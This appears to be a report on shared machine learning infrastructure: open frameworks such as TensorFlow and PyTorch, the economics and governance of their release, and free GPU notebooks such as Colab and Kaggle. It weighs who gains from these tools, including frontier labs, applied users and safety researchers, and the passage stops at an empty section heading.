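# Shared machine learning research infrastructure: who has benefited, and what that suggests about AI research assistants

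## What shared research infrastructure is, and what it means to benefit from it

Shared machine learning research infrastructure is the software, models, data services and computing that many research groups use without each having to build their own. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples. Most current work uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means giving it examples and adjusting the parameters until its outputs are right. Few research groups could produce the necessary software and hardware alone, but since about 2008 the field has built up a shared stock of both, much of it free to use.

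Nearly all shared research infrastructure consists of general-purpose tools, which help with any kind of machine learning work. A biologist, a company building the next large chatbot and a researcher testing that chatbot for dangerous abilities may all use the same software library. Targeted tools, which serve only one kind of work, are much rarer. One example would be a grant of computing time that a funder reserves for safety research.

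### What a small project needs

Suppose a hospital team wants a program that flags chest X-rays likely to show pneumonia. The team needs five things, and a shared tool now exists for each.

| Part | What the team needs | Where it can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A way to define a network and train it | Deep learning frameworks, chiefly PyTorch and TensorFlow |
| Model | A network that already recognises shapes and textures | Model hubs such as Hugging Face |
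| Data | Labelled X-rays | Public collections on Kaggle or Hugging Face, plus the hospital's own records |
| GPU | A graphics processor, the chip that does the arithmetic quickly | Free cloud notebooks such as Google Colab, or GPUs rented by the hour |
| Know-how | Sensible settings, and someone to ask when training fails | Tutorials, forums and, lately, AI research assistants |

The team would probably download a network that somebody had already trained on everyday photographs rather than train one from scratch. It would then continue the training on a few thousand X-rays, which is called fine-tuning.

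The code row leaves out the most labour. To train a network, a program calculates the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Without a framework, a researcher has to derive the formulas for the gradient by hand and code them, and a mistake can produce a program that runs without an error message but learns badly. A framework tracks the operations in the calculation and derives the gradient automatically.

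Schrimpf (2016), in *Should I use TensorFlow?*, wrote the same tiny classifier twice, once in plain Python (the programming language most researchers use) and once with Google's TensorFlow framework. The first version took 19 lines and the second 16, a small saving, and he had to write one basic function that the early TensorFlow lacked. But TensorFlow computed the gradients automatically, and those are where a mistake is most likely. He also pointed to a prize-winning image network of 2015 with more than 150 layers. Hand-written code quickly becomes unmanageable at that size, so a framework would have saved much more work there.

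### From Theano to today's tools

This report traces the line of tools from Theano, which researchers at the Université de Montréal had been developing since 2008. As Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) described in *Theano*, a user wrote a mathematical expression in Python, and Theano worked out the gradients and compiled fast code for an ordinary processor or a GPU. Torch, a second early framework, used a less common language, Lua, and its developers came from several organisations, including Facebook, Twitter and Google DeepMind.

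Caffe followed in 2014 from the University of California, Berkeley. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) complained in *Caffe* that replicating a published result could take a researcher or engineer months. Their package covered most of the table above, with code, several trained networks, recipes for reproducing them, a routine for fine-tuning and a set of tutorials. The team also promised a ready-made version on Amazon's rented computers. The code was free for any purpose, but the trained networks were restricted to academic and non-commercial use.

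Large companies then began releasing their own frameworks. Google made TensorFlow open source in November 2015, and Microsoft did the same with CNTK two months later. Development of Theano ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). PyTorch came out of Facebook's AI research group, with contributors from elsewhere. In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) presented it as a combination of four older developments: languages that treat whole arrays of numbers as single objects, automatic gradients, the free Python libraries that scientists had adopted in place of commercial software, and GPUs that anybody could buy. By the time the Washington think tank Brookings published *How open-source software shapes AI policy*, TensorFlow and PyTorch dominated deep learning, and Caffe and Theano, which had no company behind them, seemed to be fading. The remaining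 rows of the table cover hubs, notebooks and rented GPUs.

The newest addition to this infrastructure is AI research assistants, which read papers, write code, run experiments or draft results for a researcher. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that AI researchers have begun to speed up their own work with AI and that observers disagree about what this amounts to. Some see the start of a loop in which AI improves AI, while others see something closer to ordinary office software.

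### Access, use, absolute gain and relative gain

People who say that a tool "benefits" a group may mean four different things.

A group has *access* to a tool if the licence allows it, the group can afford it and it runs on the group's own machines. *Use* means that the group does work with the tool. *Absolute gain* is how much more research the group produces than it would have without the tool. *Relative gain* is the change in the group's output measured against someone else's.

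Theano shows how much access, use and gain can differ. Its licence gave practically everyone access. Al-Rfou and colleagues reported about 38,000 downloads in a month and a users' mailing list with more than 3,000 members. These figures are decent evidence of use, although one person or automated server can download a package many times. Neither figure measures gain, which depends on what the people on that list would have done without Theano. Some of them would presumably have used Torch.

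Free access does not lead to use by itself, because setting up, retraining staff and converting old work all take time. Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on the software business, points out that economists count this time as part of the price. A large company can spare an engineer for a month to do this work, but a hospital team of three may not be able to.

### How everyone can gain while the leader pulls away

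Two hypothetical laboratories do the same kind of project. Each project has a software phase, in which people write and debug the code, and an experiment phase, in which computers run it. The software phase takes each laboratory 10 weeks. The experiments then take the small laboratory 10 weeks on its one GPU and the large laboratory 2 weeks on its cluster. A new free framework cuts the software phase to one week for both.

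| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory | Large laboratory's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 + 10 = 20 weeks | 10 + 2 = 12 weeks | 20 ÷ 12 = 1.7 times as fast |
| After | 1 + 10 = 11 weeks | 1 + 2 = 3 weeks | 11 ÷ 3 = 3.7 times as fast |

Both laboratories have the same access to the tool, make the same use of it and save the same nine weeks. The small one now completes 1.8 times as many projects a year as before, while the large one completes four times as many because software had caused nearly all of its delays.

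The result depends on where the large laboratory started, though. A tool that only gives everyone else what the leader already has will narrow the leader's advantage. If the large laboratory already had good software and spent only 2 weeks on that phase, it took 4 weeks per project before the free framework arrived and was 5 times as fast as its small rival. With the framework, it takes 3 weeks and is 3.7 times as fast. This case is quite realistic for some tools. Schrimpf recounts that Google had an in-house system, DistBelief, behind products such as Search and Translate before it gave TensorFlow away.

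We measure relative gain by the ratio between the two laboratories' output, because the difference widens whenever two unequal groups grow at the same rate. In that second version, the large laboratory went from 13 projects a year to about 17, and the small one from 2.6 to 4.7. The difference between them grew from about 10 projects to nearly 13, so someone could claim that the large laboratory had pulled further ahead, even though the small one grew by a larger proportion.

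### Complements

In both versions the large laboratory ends up 3.7 times as fast because of its cluster. Economists would call the cluster a complement of the free framework. A complement is something people want more of when something else gets cheaper. Joel on Software gives the example of flights to Miami. If they get cheaper, more people fly there, and hotels can fill more rooms even though they don't sell the flights. In machine learning, the complements of free code are the other things a project needs, such as computing, data and skilled staff.

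The same idea gives companies a reason to fund free software. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," the essay says, meaning that a company wants the products used alongside its own to be as cheap as possible. It says IBM supported open software because it was becoming a consulting business. The essay admits that some of its examples are weak, and that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing when they gave away their web browser. A free release is therefore not always evidence of a strategy, but the arithmetic of the two laboratories doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

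Brookings applied a similar argument to AI. It said that Google, Facebook and Amazon stay ahead mainly through exclusive data and networks of users that attract more users, so sharing their algorithms with competitors hardly affects their position. It also said that scientists in many fields gain from open AI tools "perhaps even more than technology companies". Both claims can be true, because the first is about the companies' position against rivals and the second is about how much new work became possible for scientists. Neither claim is based on measured research output.

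Free code makes the data and expertise used with it more valuable, and the biggest organisation doesn't necessarily have all of these. A hospital, for example, has X-rays that no technology company owns and radiologists who can label them.

### Who is "less cautious"?

A recurring worry, which contains more than one claim, is that general-purpose tools mostly serve the larger and less cautious part of the field, and that AI research assistants open to everyone will do the same.

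Shared tools can "mostly serve" people outside safety research simply because there are more of them. If, for illustration, a hundred people apply machine learning for every one who studies its dangers, and all of them use PyTorch, then about 99% of the use lies outside safety research. The same would have been true of electricity. The claim worth testing is that a tool raises the output of people who make AI more powerful by a larger factor than it raises the output of people who try to make it safe.

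A group is "less cautious" when its work could plausibly cause serious harm on a large scale and its precautions fall short of that hazard. The hospital team does no safety research, but that does not make it less cautious in this sense, because fine-tuning an X-ray classifier brings nobody closer to a system that humans cannot control. The team does owe its patients careful clinical testing, and skipping that would be ordinary medical carelessness. Some applied users do meet the definition, whatever the size of their group. Brookings noted that easier tools also help people who want to mount cyberattacks or make deepfakes.

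The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a rough measure of safety at the frontier companies. A panel of seven experts graded nine leading AI companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on preparation for existential risks, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems came near specified danger points.

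The letter grades warrant some scepticism because the institute campaigns on AI risk, several of the panellists are public critics of the industry, and an index built largely on published documents will favour companies that publish a lot. The ranking is probably more informative than the grades. It shows a wide spread among companies doing broadly similar work, and it suggests that smaller companies are not necessarily more cautious. Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the largest companies in the world, scored well above Mistral, a far smaller firm that finished last.

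### Three groups

"The field" is therefore too coarse a unit, and it helps to divide it in three.

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Much of their effort goes into capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems more capable.

Applied and academic users are the many researchers and firms who apply or study machine learning without pushing that frontier. They include the hospital team and most university laboratories and start-ups. They also include the scientists Brookings found using Keras, a simplified layer on top of TensorFlow, to pick out parts of mRNA molecules or build neural interfaces for people with poor sight.

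Safety researchers try to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. They work on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a network) and tests for dangerous capabilities. There are few of them compared with the other two groups.

Safety researchers and frontier developers have to be distinguished by their work, because some employers do both kinds. Anthropic trains frontier models and also employs interpretability researchers, who count as safety researchers even though they may have access to a frontier developer's computers. Some projects are hard to classify, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. People also move between the two groups. The 2016 Theano paper has a long list of authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Facebook,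 academics from Montreal to Mumbai, a member of AI Impacts (which studies the long-run consequences of AI), and Paul Christiano, who was then at Berkeley and later became one of the best-known alignment researchers.

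## Open deep learning frameworks: TensorFlow and PyTorch

Deep learning frameworks compute gradients by automatic differentiation, so researchers do not have to derive them by hand. The method is easiest to understand on a network with one parameter.

### Automatic differentiation in two steps

The network multiplies its input by the parameter, w, to make a prediction, and the error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. In this example, the input is 2, the right answer is 5 and w is currently 3.

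| Step | Running forwards | Running backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make a prediction: p = w × 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | p changes 2 times as fast as w |
| Measure the error: e = (p − 5)² | (6 − 5)² = 1 | e changes 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 times as fast as p |

Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient, 2 × 2 = 4. If w rises by a tiny amount, the error rises by about four times that amount. For example, raising w from 3 to 3.01 raises the prediction from 6 to 6.02 and the error from 1 to about 1.04. Training therefore lowers w to reduce the error. Lowering w by a tenth of the gradient, from 3 to 2.6, reduces the prediction to 5.2 and the error to 0.04.

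The same multiplication works for a chain of any length, but a researcher working by hand would have to redo the formula and its code after each change to the network. A cruder method, which needs no formulas, is to change one parameter slightly, run the network again and see how the error changes. But a network with a million parameters would then need a million extra runs for every adjustment.

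A framework contains a rule for how fast the output of each basic operation changes with its input. For example, x² changes 2x times as fast as x. As the network runs forwards, the framework records each operation in order. It then goes through the record backwards, multiplying the rates, and gets the gradient for every parameter in a single pass.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at MIT, explain why programmers standardised differentiation so early. It takes many steps but hardly varies from one model to the next, so one good program can do it for everybody. Preparing a dataset takes fewer steps, but they differ for each dataset, and much of that work is still improvised.

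### Why Google gave TensorFlow away

Theano, Torch and Caffe were already free when Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. Unlike them, TensorFlow was built by a large company for its own products. According to *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022), it was simpler and more stable than the frameworks then in common use, and the same system could run on a phone or on a large machine with several GPUs. Many observers had expected Google to keep such software to itself.

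Google said publicly that it released TensorFlow as open source so that outsiders would improve it. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, quote Jeff Dean of Google hoping that the community would adopt TensorFlow and contribute to it. They list recruitment among the other reported motives. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also thought Google wanted to attract developers and new hires.

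Rock mentions some further reasons. Outside programmers had built their own open versions of MapReduce, an earlier Google technology, and Google's staff would have needed retraining to use them. Google also had a growing cloud business, which rents out the computers that people need once they have the free software. The essay on commoditising complements describes the same reasoning. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* adds that a widely adopted release can give a firm more control over how the technology develops and make customers less likely to switch to competitors.

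In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's interview *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), Rock gave most weight to the labour market. Developers with the right skills were rare and expensive, he said, so companies turned to open tools that made the skills easier to learn. This is an economist's interpretation of the incentives, and people at Google may not have reasoned that way. Rock allows that Google may have had several motives, but his study is about what the release did for other companies.

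### What the release was worth to other companies

Rock treated the release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than the researcher, determines who gets the treatment. The researcher then compares people or firms that the event affected strongly with others that it affected weakly. Companies outside Google had no say in the release, and most did not expect it, but they differed greatly in how much use they could make of people who knew deep learning.

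Rock measured this difference with data from LinkedIn, where members list their jobs and skills. The study draws on more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records. For each quarter from 2014 to the end of 2017, he counted the AI skills listed by employees of each publicly traded firm except Google, and matched the counts to the firm's accounts and stock market value.

Rock's method is difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, a firm with many AI-skilled employees gains $5 billion in market value after the release, while a firm with none gains $3 billion. If both would otherwise have gained the same amount, the release was worth the extra $2 billion. Rock also adjusts for each firm's assets, its workforce's education, its employees' other technical skills and anything about the firm that stayed constant over the period.

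A firm with 1 percent more AI skills gained between $7.2 million and $11.2 million more in market value after the release, depending on the adjustments. Rock's headline figure is about $11 million. The gap between firms with and without AI skills began to widen around the end of 2015, with no clear trend before then. Rock also ran the test on skills that the release should not have affected much, such as advertising, management and linear regression (a much older statistical method), and found no comparable jump.

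Most of the gain went to firms that already had a lot of AI skill. Without the top fifth of firms, the estimate drops to a little over $3 million per 1 percent and is only weakly significant. Another version of the analysis compares each AI-using firm with a blend of non-users whose value had moved in a similar way before the release. The estimated average gain is about $1.6 billion for the 605 firms with any AI skills and about $14.3 billion for the 60 that already had deep learning skills. Those 60 firms clearly gained the most, although the size of their gain is very uncertain (the standard error is $4.9 billion).

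Rock found no matching rise in productivity up to the end of 2017. If TensorFlow had quickly made companies better at their work, those with more AI skills should have started to get more revenue from the same assets and staff, but he found no statistically significant relation between AI skills and productivity.

### How a company can gain without producing more

To explain this, Rock argues that cheaper talent raises the value of things a company already owns. For example, a retailer might have spent years building a clean database of its sales. Ten engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, use it to bring in $4 million, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If a free, well-documented framework then leads many more people to learn deep learning, the retailer can hire ten equally good engineers for $250,000 each. The database still brings in $4 million, so productivity is unchanged, but the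 profit rises to $1.5 million.

Investors who expect this will pay more for the retailer's shares before any new engineers have finished their training. A competitor can hire the cheaper engineers too, but it would first have to build a database, and by then the retailer will have had years of extra profit. The database is a complement to the skills that the framework makes common.

Rock reached this explanation partly by ruling out others. One alternative was that the release helped companies whose jobs machine learning could change the most. He scored the tasks in each company's workforce and found no such gain. Those companies even lost value towards the end of the period. He did not have detailed data on pay, so the fall in the cost of talent is a prediction of the theory rather than something he observed.

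Market value is also an imperfect measure because share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be too optimistic. Investors may not have known which companies had AI staff, since data of the kind Rock used was less common in 2015. He responds that a rough idea would have been enough, and his results hold when he only sorts firms into users and non-users. Timing is a harder problem because his data are quarterly, so he cannot separate TensorFlow's effect from that of other AI news in late 2015. He acknowledges that a "similar shock" to the supply of talent could have caused the effect.

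His main estimates are also in dollars, which matters for the question of who pulls ahead. The companies with the most AI skill gained the most money, but they may not have grown by a larger *proportion* than the rest. The study doesn't cover universities, private start-ups or Google. It is good evidence that established companies profited from free software they had not written, but it provides very little evidence about research output.

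### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

TensorFlow became popular first, but researchers left it for PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released to the public in 2017. The two frameworks differed most in how researchers wrote programs.

In the first version of TensorFlow, as in Theano, the user described the entire calculation as a graph of connected operations, then told the framework to run it. Having the whole calculation in advance allowed the framework to plan it efficiently. But the lines of code that defined the graph had finished running before the calculation began, so it was hard to tell which line had caused an error.

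PyTorch runs each line of code immediately, as ordinary Python does, and records operations as it goes. A researcher can stop in the middle and print a value, and the network can have a different shape for each example. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell mention Tree-LSTMs, networks whose structure follows the grammar of the input sentence, as a design that this style of programming made conceivable.

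*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 people, several of whom said they had moved to PyTorch because they found TensorFlow's graphs unintuitive. Speed is a less convincing explanation, because *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparison in which TensorFlow was faster on small images and PyTorch on large ones. Google evidently saw the graphs as a problem too. In 2019 it released TensorFlow 2.0, whose immediate execution mirrored PyTorch's, as *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) notes.

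By then it was too late to win researchers back. In June 2022 the website Papers with Code found that 62% of public implementations of research papers used PyTorch, 7% used TensorFlow and 1% used JAX, a newer Google framework. Among papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference that named a framework, PyTorch's share was about 80%, according to the *Comparative Survey*. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that almost 70% of machine learning papers with code use PyTorch.

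These percentages don't form a trend, because each has a different denominator. They also leave out work with unpublished code, which includes much of what frontier developers do. JAX is probably more important than its 1% suggests, since Google DeepMind has publicly adopted it. Industry was slower to change than academia. TensorFlow was still slightly ahead of PyTorch in a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

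### What a common tool does to research

All 23 of Langenkamp and Yue's interviewees used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. In 2016 the field was still split among half a dozen frameworks. Judging by the interviews, this standardisation has had several effects, most of them helpful to small groups.

Sharing work has become much easier. Around 2012, it took serious engineering to handle a network with a million parameters. Ten years later, as Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point out, anybody with suitable hardware could download one with more than 170 billion. Libraries built on top of the frameworks, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, handle much of the loading and running of such models. Help is also easy to find, because so many people have already asked about the same problems online. Some users who began contributing fixes were later hired by the organisation behind the project.

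Standardisation also makes some kinds of research easier than others. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fast Downward is harder to install, and when they searched the web for its errors, they found no answer for most of them. They also found more than 15,000 job advertisements on the site Indeed that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning.

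Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suggest that good tools draw people to deep learning, companies hire those people, and the companies then pay for better tools. But deep learning might have won anyway because it works better. They admit that the two explanations are hard to separate, and twenty-three interviews can't settle the question. If they are right, the effect matters in practice because the neglected methods are sometimes the ones that give guarantees. Engineers who have to show that flight software contains no bugs use theorem provers, which are closely related to automated planning, and a neural network can't give them the same assurance.

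A general-purpose tool is more useful for some purposes than others. PyTorch is very useful to anyone who trains or studies neural networks, including frontier developers and most of the people who examine their models for dangers. It is much less useful to researchers who think safe systems should be built on something other than neural networks.

### Who steers PyTorch

Someone still controls free software, and their small decisions can affect who benefits. For example, if a framework runs badly on a company's chips, few researchers will buy those chips.

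Meta ran PyTorch for most of its history. Osborne and colleagues studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers while a single company ran each. They found that in each project, employees of the host company wrote about 80% of the commits (sets of code changes by one contributor) that came from companies. Their interviews with ten contributors also showed an imbalance of power, since the host could make decisions alone and might even change the licence.

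Meta's control over PyTorch was rather extreme. Yue and Nagle explain that only a Meta employee could give a change final approval, because Meta ran its own products on the newest version of the code. Outsiders had some leverage because they could use the open code to start a competing version, and a host company that depends on goodwill has to take that seriously. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell recall that Facebook once tried and failed to change the licence of React, its popular tool for building websites.

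In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open software. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* named a board with members from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, which gave companies other than Meta a say in PyTorch's future. Meta promised to keep investing, and said the transfer would change neither the code nor the way developers worked. The licence stayed open, so people could use PyTorch as before.

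The transfer is useful to researchers because it changed who controlled the technology without changing who had access to it. Usually, a company that gives up control of a technology also opens up access at the same time, and nobody can tell which of the two made the difference.

### What happened when Meta gave up control

In a draft dated April 2025, Yue and Nagle collected every commit to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023 and tried to identify the 4,138 contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. Meta employed about a third of the contributors, and Meta staff wrote more than 70% of the commits over the project's whole history. Another 569 contributors worked for other companies. Only 145 could be linked to universities, although many of the 2,022 with no known affiliation may have been academics using private email accounts.

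The table gives the share of each group's contributors who made at least one commit in an average month, calculated from Yue and Nagle's regression results. The transition is the half-year when some companies already knew about the plan.

| Contributors from | Before April 2022 | Transition, April to September 2022 | After, from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Other companies, all | 11% | 15% | 15% |
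| of these, chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| of these, everyone else | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Yue and Nagle estimate that contributions from outside companies rose by about 25%, but they divide the rise by the later level. Measured against the starting level, the rise is about 35%. The lasting part of the increase is not statistically significant across all outside companies. The increase among chip makers is significant and accounts for the whole change. Cloud providers and application developers contributed no more than before.

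Meta's activity on PyTorch fell sharply after the announcement that the project would move to a foundation, but only from an unusual peak to roughly its earlier average. Because Meta's participation had been climbing for some time, the drop becomes significant if the comparison uses only the final year before the transfer. Several of Meta's experienced contributors also made their last commits just before the announcement. Meta chose when to transfer the project and may already have been planning to invest less, so the transfer may not have caused the drop. Activity across the whole project rose very little, far less than the publicity around the foundation had led people to expect.

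Yue and Nagle explain the chip makers' behaviour with the economic concept of hold-up. Suppose a small chip company spends two years writing the code that lets PyTorch run on its processors. While Meta controls PyTorch, it could drop support for those processors and make that work worthless. Fearing this, the company invests less or stays away. A firm that only builds an app with PyTorch faces less risk because it relies on the same basic commands as everyone else, which Meta is unlikely to break. Moving control from a single company to a board should therefore ease the chip maker's fear but hardly change the app developer's position, which matches the data.

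OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the transfer, and the boom that followed gave every chip maker a reason to work on AI software. To test whether the boom caused the increase, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which remained under Google's control throughout. If the boom were responsible, chip makers should have become relatively more active there too, but they did not. Board seats do not explain the increase either, since most of it came from chip makers that had no seat at the start, and Amazon and Microsoft, which had seats, did not step up their work.

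Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell. It already had great influence over PyTorch and sold the most popular GPUs, so Yue and Nagle guess that it never had much to fear from Meta.

The study is fairly convincing about the chip makers because the result holds against several comparison groups, but it is a draft and covers only one event. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no part in the analysis, and the finding that its takeover brought little extra activity does not favor the foundation.

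Companies have continued to join the PyTorch Foundation, which announced in May 2026 that Alibaba Cloud had become a Platinum member. The foundation also runs an outreach programme for university laboratories, including ones at Berkeley, Stanford and Caltech, to help students learn open-source skills and to find projects worth supporting. The programme is useful to universities but does not give them a vote. The board members that Yue and Nagle list are all companies, most of which sell chips, computing or AI services.

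### Do open frameworks entrench large companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness does not by itself break up the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies can use it to strengthen their position. Frameworks are part of their case, because a company whose framework everybody uses can shape the whole field's habits to suit its own systems.

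The evidence on control mostly supports them. Meta and Google employees wrote most of the code for the two main frameworks and decided what went into them, while Caffe and Theano, which came from universities, fell out of use. Meta later shared control of PyTorch with other large companies, and the businesses that responded were chip makers with products to sell. Some of these are small compared with Nvidia, so researchers may eventually have a wider choice of hardware. But it would be an exaggeration to say that the change gave power to users.

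They are also right that big companies got something in return. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list recruitment, influence over the software's direction and improvements to existing products, and they credit the sharing of PyTorch with better face recognition and image captioning at Meta. Rock's results only partly fit the charge. The companies that gained most already had the most AI skill, but he found gains across hundreds of firms other than the one that released the software.

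The history of TensorFlow is the best evidence on the other side. Google had a famous name, a two-year lead and the most popular framework in the world, but it still lost most researchers to PyTorch, which was more pleasant to use. A framework evidently doesn't lock people in very tightly when the alternative is also free. But researchers moved from one large company's framework to another's, so this is better evidence about how secure any single company is than about how secure large companies are as a group.

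Small users also gained a great deal. People with no identifiable company behind them wrote only 11% of PyTorch's commits, but by Yue and Nagle's count they made up more than 90% of the nearly 23,000 people who had reported issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests. Some of them surely worked for companies and used a private account. Still, people who report an issue have generally tried to use the software, and most of them were not on Meta's or Nvidia's staff. They got the same code as Meta's own engineers without having to pay for a licence or ask permission.

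It is harder to say how much worse off small groups would have been without Google and Meta, because somebody else might have improved the older free frameworks. But Meta has had hundreds of engineers working on PyTorch, and volunteers and university staff probably could not have kept up with new chips and ever larger models as quickly. Small groups would probably have had a worse tool, or more of them would have had to write their own.

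The charge is weakest on the separate question of whether large companies also pulled further ahead in research. The arithmetic of the two laboratories suggests that TensorFlow should have narrowed the lead of Google, which already had good software, and widened the lead of any company with a big cluster but poor software. None of these studies compares large and small groups' research output before and after a release, so they don't measure either effect.

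The frameworks could not supply the other things a project needs, such as data and computing power. In 2022, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected attention to move from frameworks to large pretrained models and tools for handling data, and they expected the largest data tools to stay proprietary. They saw both data tools and computing becoming concentrated in a few firms. If they were right, the entrenchment that Widder, Whittaker and West describe owes more to companies' control of data and computers than to the code they released.

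## Free cloud notebooks: Google Colab and Kaggle

A free framework is of little use to someone without a GPU. Google Colab and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions and datasets, lend GPUs to the public through free cloud notebooks, which are browser documents whose code runs on a remote machine. These notebooks give small groups computing power that frameworks can't, but the amount is small and Google decides who gets it.

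### How a free session works

A notebook is a page of text with boxes of Python code in it. Colab is a hosted version of Jupyter, an open-source notebook program, as Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. When a user runs a box, the code goes to a virtual machine, which is a walled-off part of a computer in a data centre, and the result appears under the box. Google Drive stores the notebook, so people can share it like any other document. Google deletes the virtual machine once the user has been idle for a while, along with anything installed on it, so many notebooks begin with code that installs everything again.

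A free Colab session lasts 12 hours at most. Google doesn't guarantee a GPU, and it doesn't publish the usage limits, partly because they keep changing. It gives priority to people actively programming in a notebook, which helps a student working through an exercise but not a researcher who wants to leave a long job running overnight. Customers on the Pro+ plan can run code continuously for up to 24 hours if they have bought enough credit. Since September 2026, subscribers to Google's general AI plans have also had priority access to faster chips (Shumway, Govindaraju and LaPresta, 2026, *Colab is now part of your Google AI plan*).

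Kaggle's free allowance is easier to plan around than Colab's. *Day 5｜Colab 額度不夠啦* (微微探索中, 2026), a blog post by a final-year student in Taiwan building a program to check Taiwanese pronunciation, puts it at about 30 GPU-hours a week, in sessions of up to about nine hours. The student had fine-tuned a first model on Colab without trouble, but Colab supplied no GPU for the second, larger attempt, and a CPU was far too slow. The student moved the work to a laptop, where one training run took 16 hours and the saved copies of the model filled the disk, and learned about Kaggle only later.

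### What one session can do

The free GPU is usually an Nvidia T4. datawookie's *Running LLMs in Google Colab* (2026) lists it among the free options in July 2026, and *Patent Claim Generation by Fine-Tuning OpenAI GPT-2* (2019) reports the same chip on Colab.

A T4 can do at most 65 trillion operations a second in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits to save time and memory. Real programs spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose one reaches 30% of that peak, or 19.5 trillion operations a second. A full session of twelve hours (43,200 seconds) would then do about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

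A recent frontier training run might take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a rough estimate because companies rarely publish the figure. That is about as much arithmetic as 600 million sessions, or ten million people each keeping a free T4 busy day and night for a month. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, nobody is going to train a frontier model on free notebooks.

Fine-tuning needs far less compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a full session could train a one-billion-parameter model on roughly 140 million tokens, far more than most small projects have.

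Memory usually runs out first. A T4 has about 15 gigabytes, which must hold the parameters, their gradients and the intermediate results of the calculation. In 2019 that was enough to fine-tune all 117 million parameters of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The next size up, with 345 million parameters, fitted only with a memory-saving workaround.

Software now lets the same chip do much more. When Google released a command-line tool for Colab in June 2026, its example was fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on a T4 to write database queries. The example uses QLoRA, which stores the original parameters in compressed form and trains only a small set of new ones, so the training is lighter than in the 2019 project. An AI agent starts the machine, installs the software, runs the training script, downloads the result and shuts the machine down.

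UW-Madison Data Science's guide *Google Colab* recommends the service for teaching, quick prototypes, exploring data and small to medium deep learning projects. Colab also works well for analysing small models. A researcher who wants to see what happens inside GPT-2 as it processes a sentence only has to run the model, which takes much less memory than training it. Free notebooks are therefore well suited to interpretability lessons.

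The relative gain from free cloud notebooks goes almost entirely to people with very little computing power. These are mostly applied and academic users, along with some safety researchers who study small models. A free T4 GPU lets a student who has no GPU run some experiments, but it adds practically nothing for a company that already owns many thousands of better chips. A free framework, by contrast, can be worth most to the owner of a large cluster.

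### How many people use Colab, and what Google gets

Colab had more than 10 million monthly active users in December 2023, including millions of students, according to *Democratizing access to AI-enabled coding with Colab* (Perry, 2023). Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. The number is good evidence of wide use, but it doesn't show how many people were doing research, because it counts anyone who used Colab that month, including people who drew a chart for homework and never used a GPU.

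Perry, who managed Colab at Google, also describes a visit to HausaNLP, a team in Kano, Nigeria, that uses Colab in its work on bringing Nigerian languages into language models. Companies tend to pick appealing examples for their announcements, but a frontier developer would be unlikely to prioritize this project, which depends more on the team's knowledge of the languages than on a big cluster.

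Google pays for the free machines, but it earns money when some users outgrow them and buy a subscription or rent from its cloud business. It also collects prompts, related code and output from people who use Colab's built-in AI assistant, and uses them to improve its products and machine learning technology. So a frontier developer does gain something from the students' sessions, although nobody outside Google can say how much that data is worth.

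### Pooling free GPUs to train a Bengali language model

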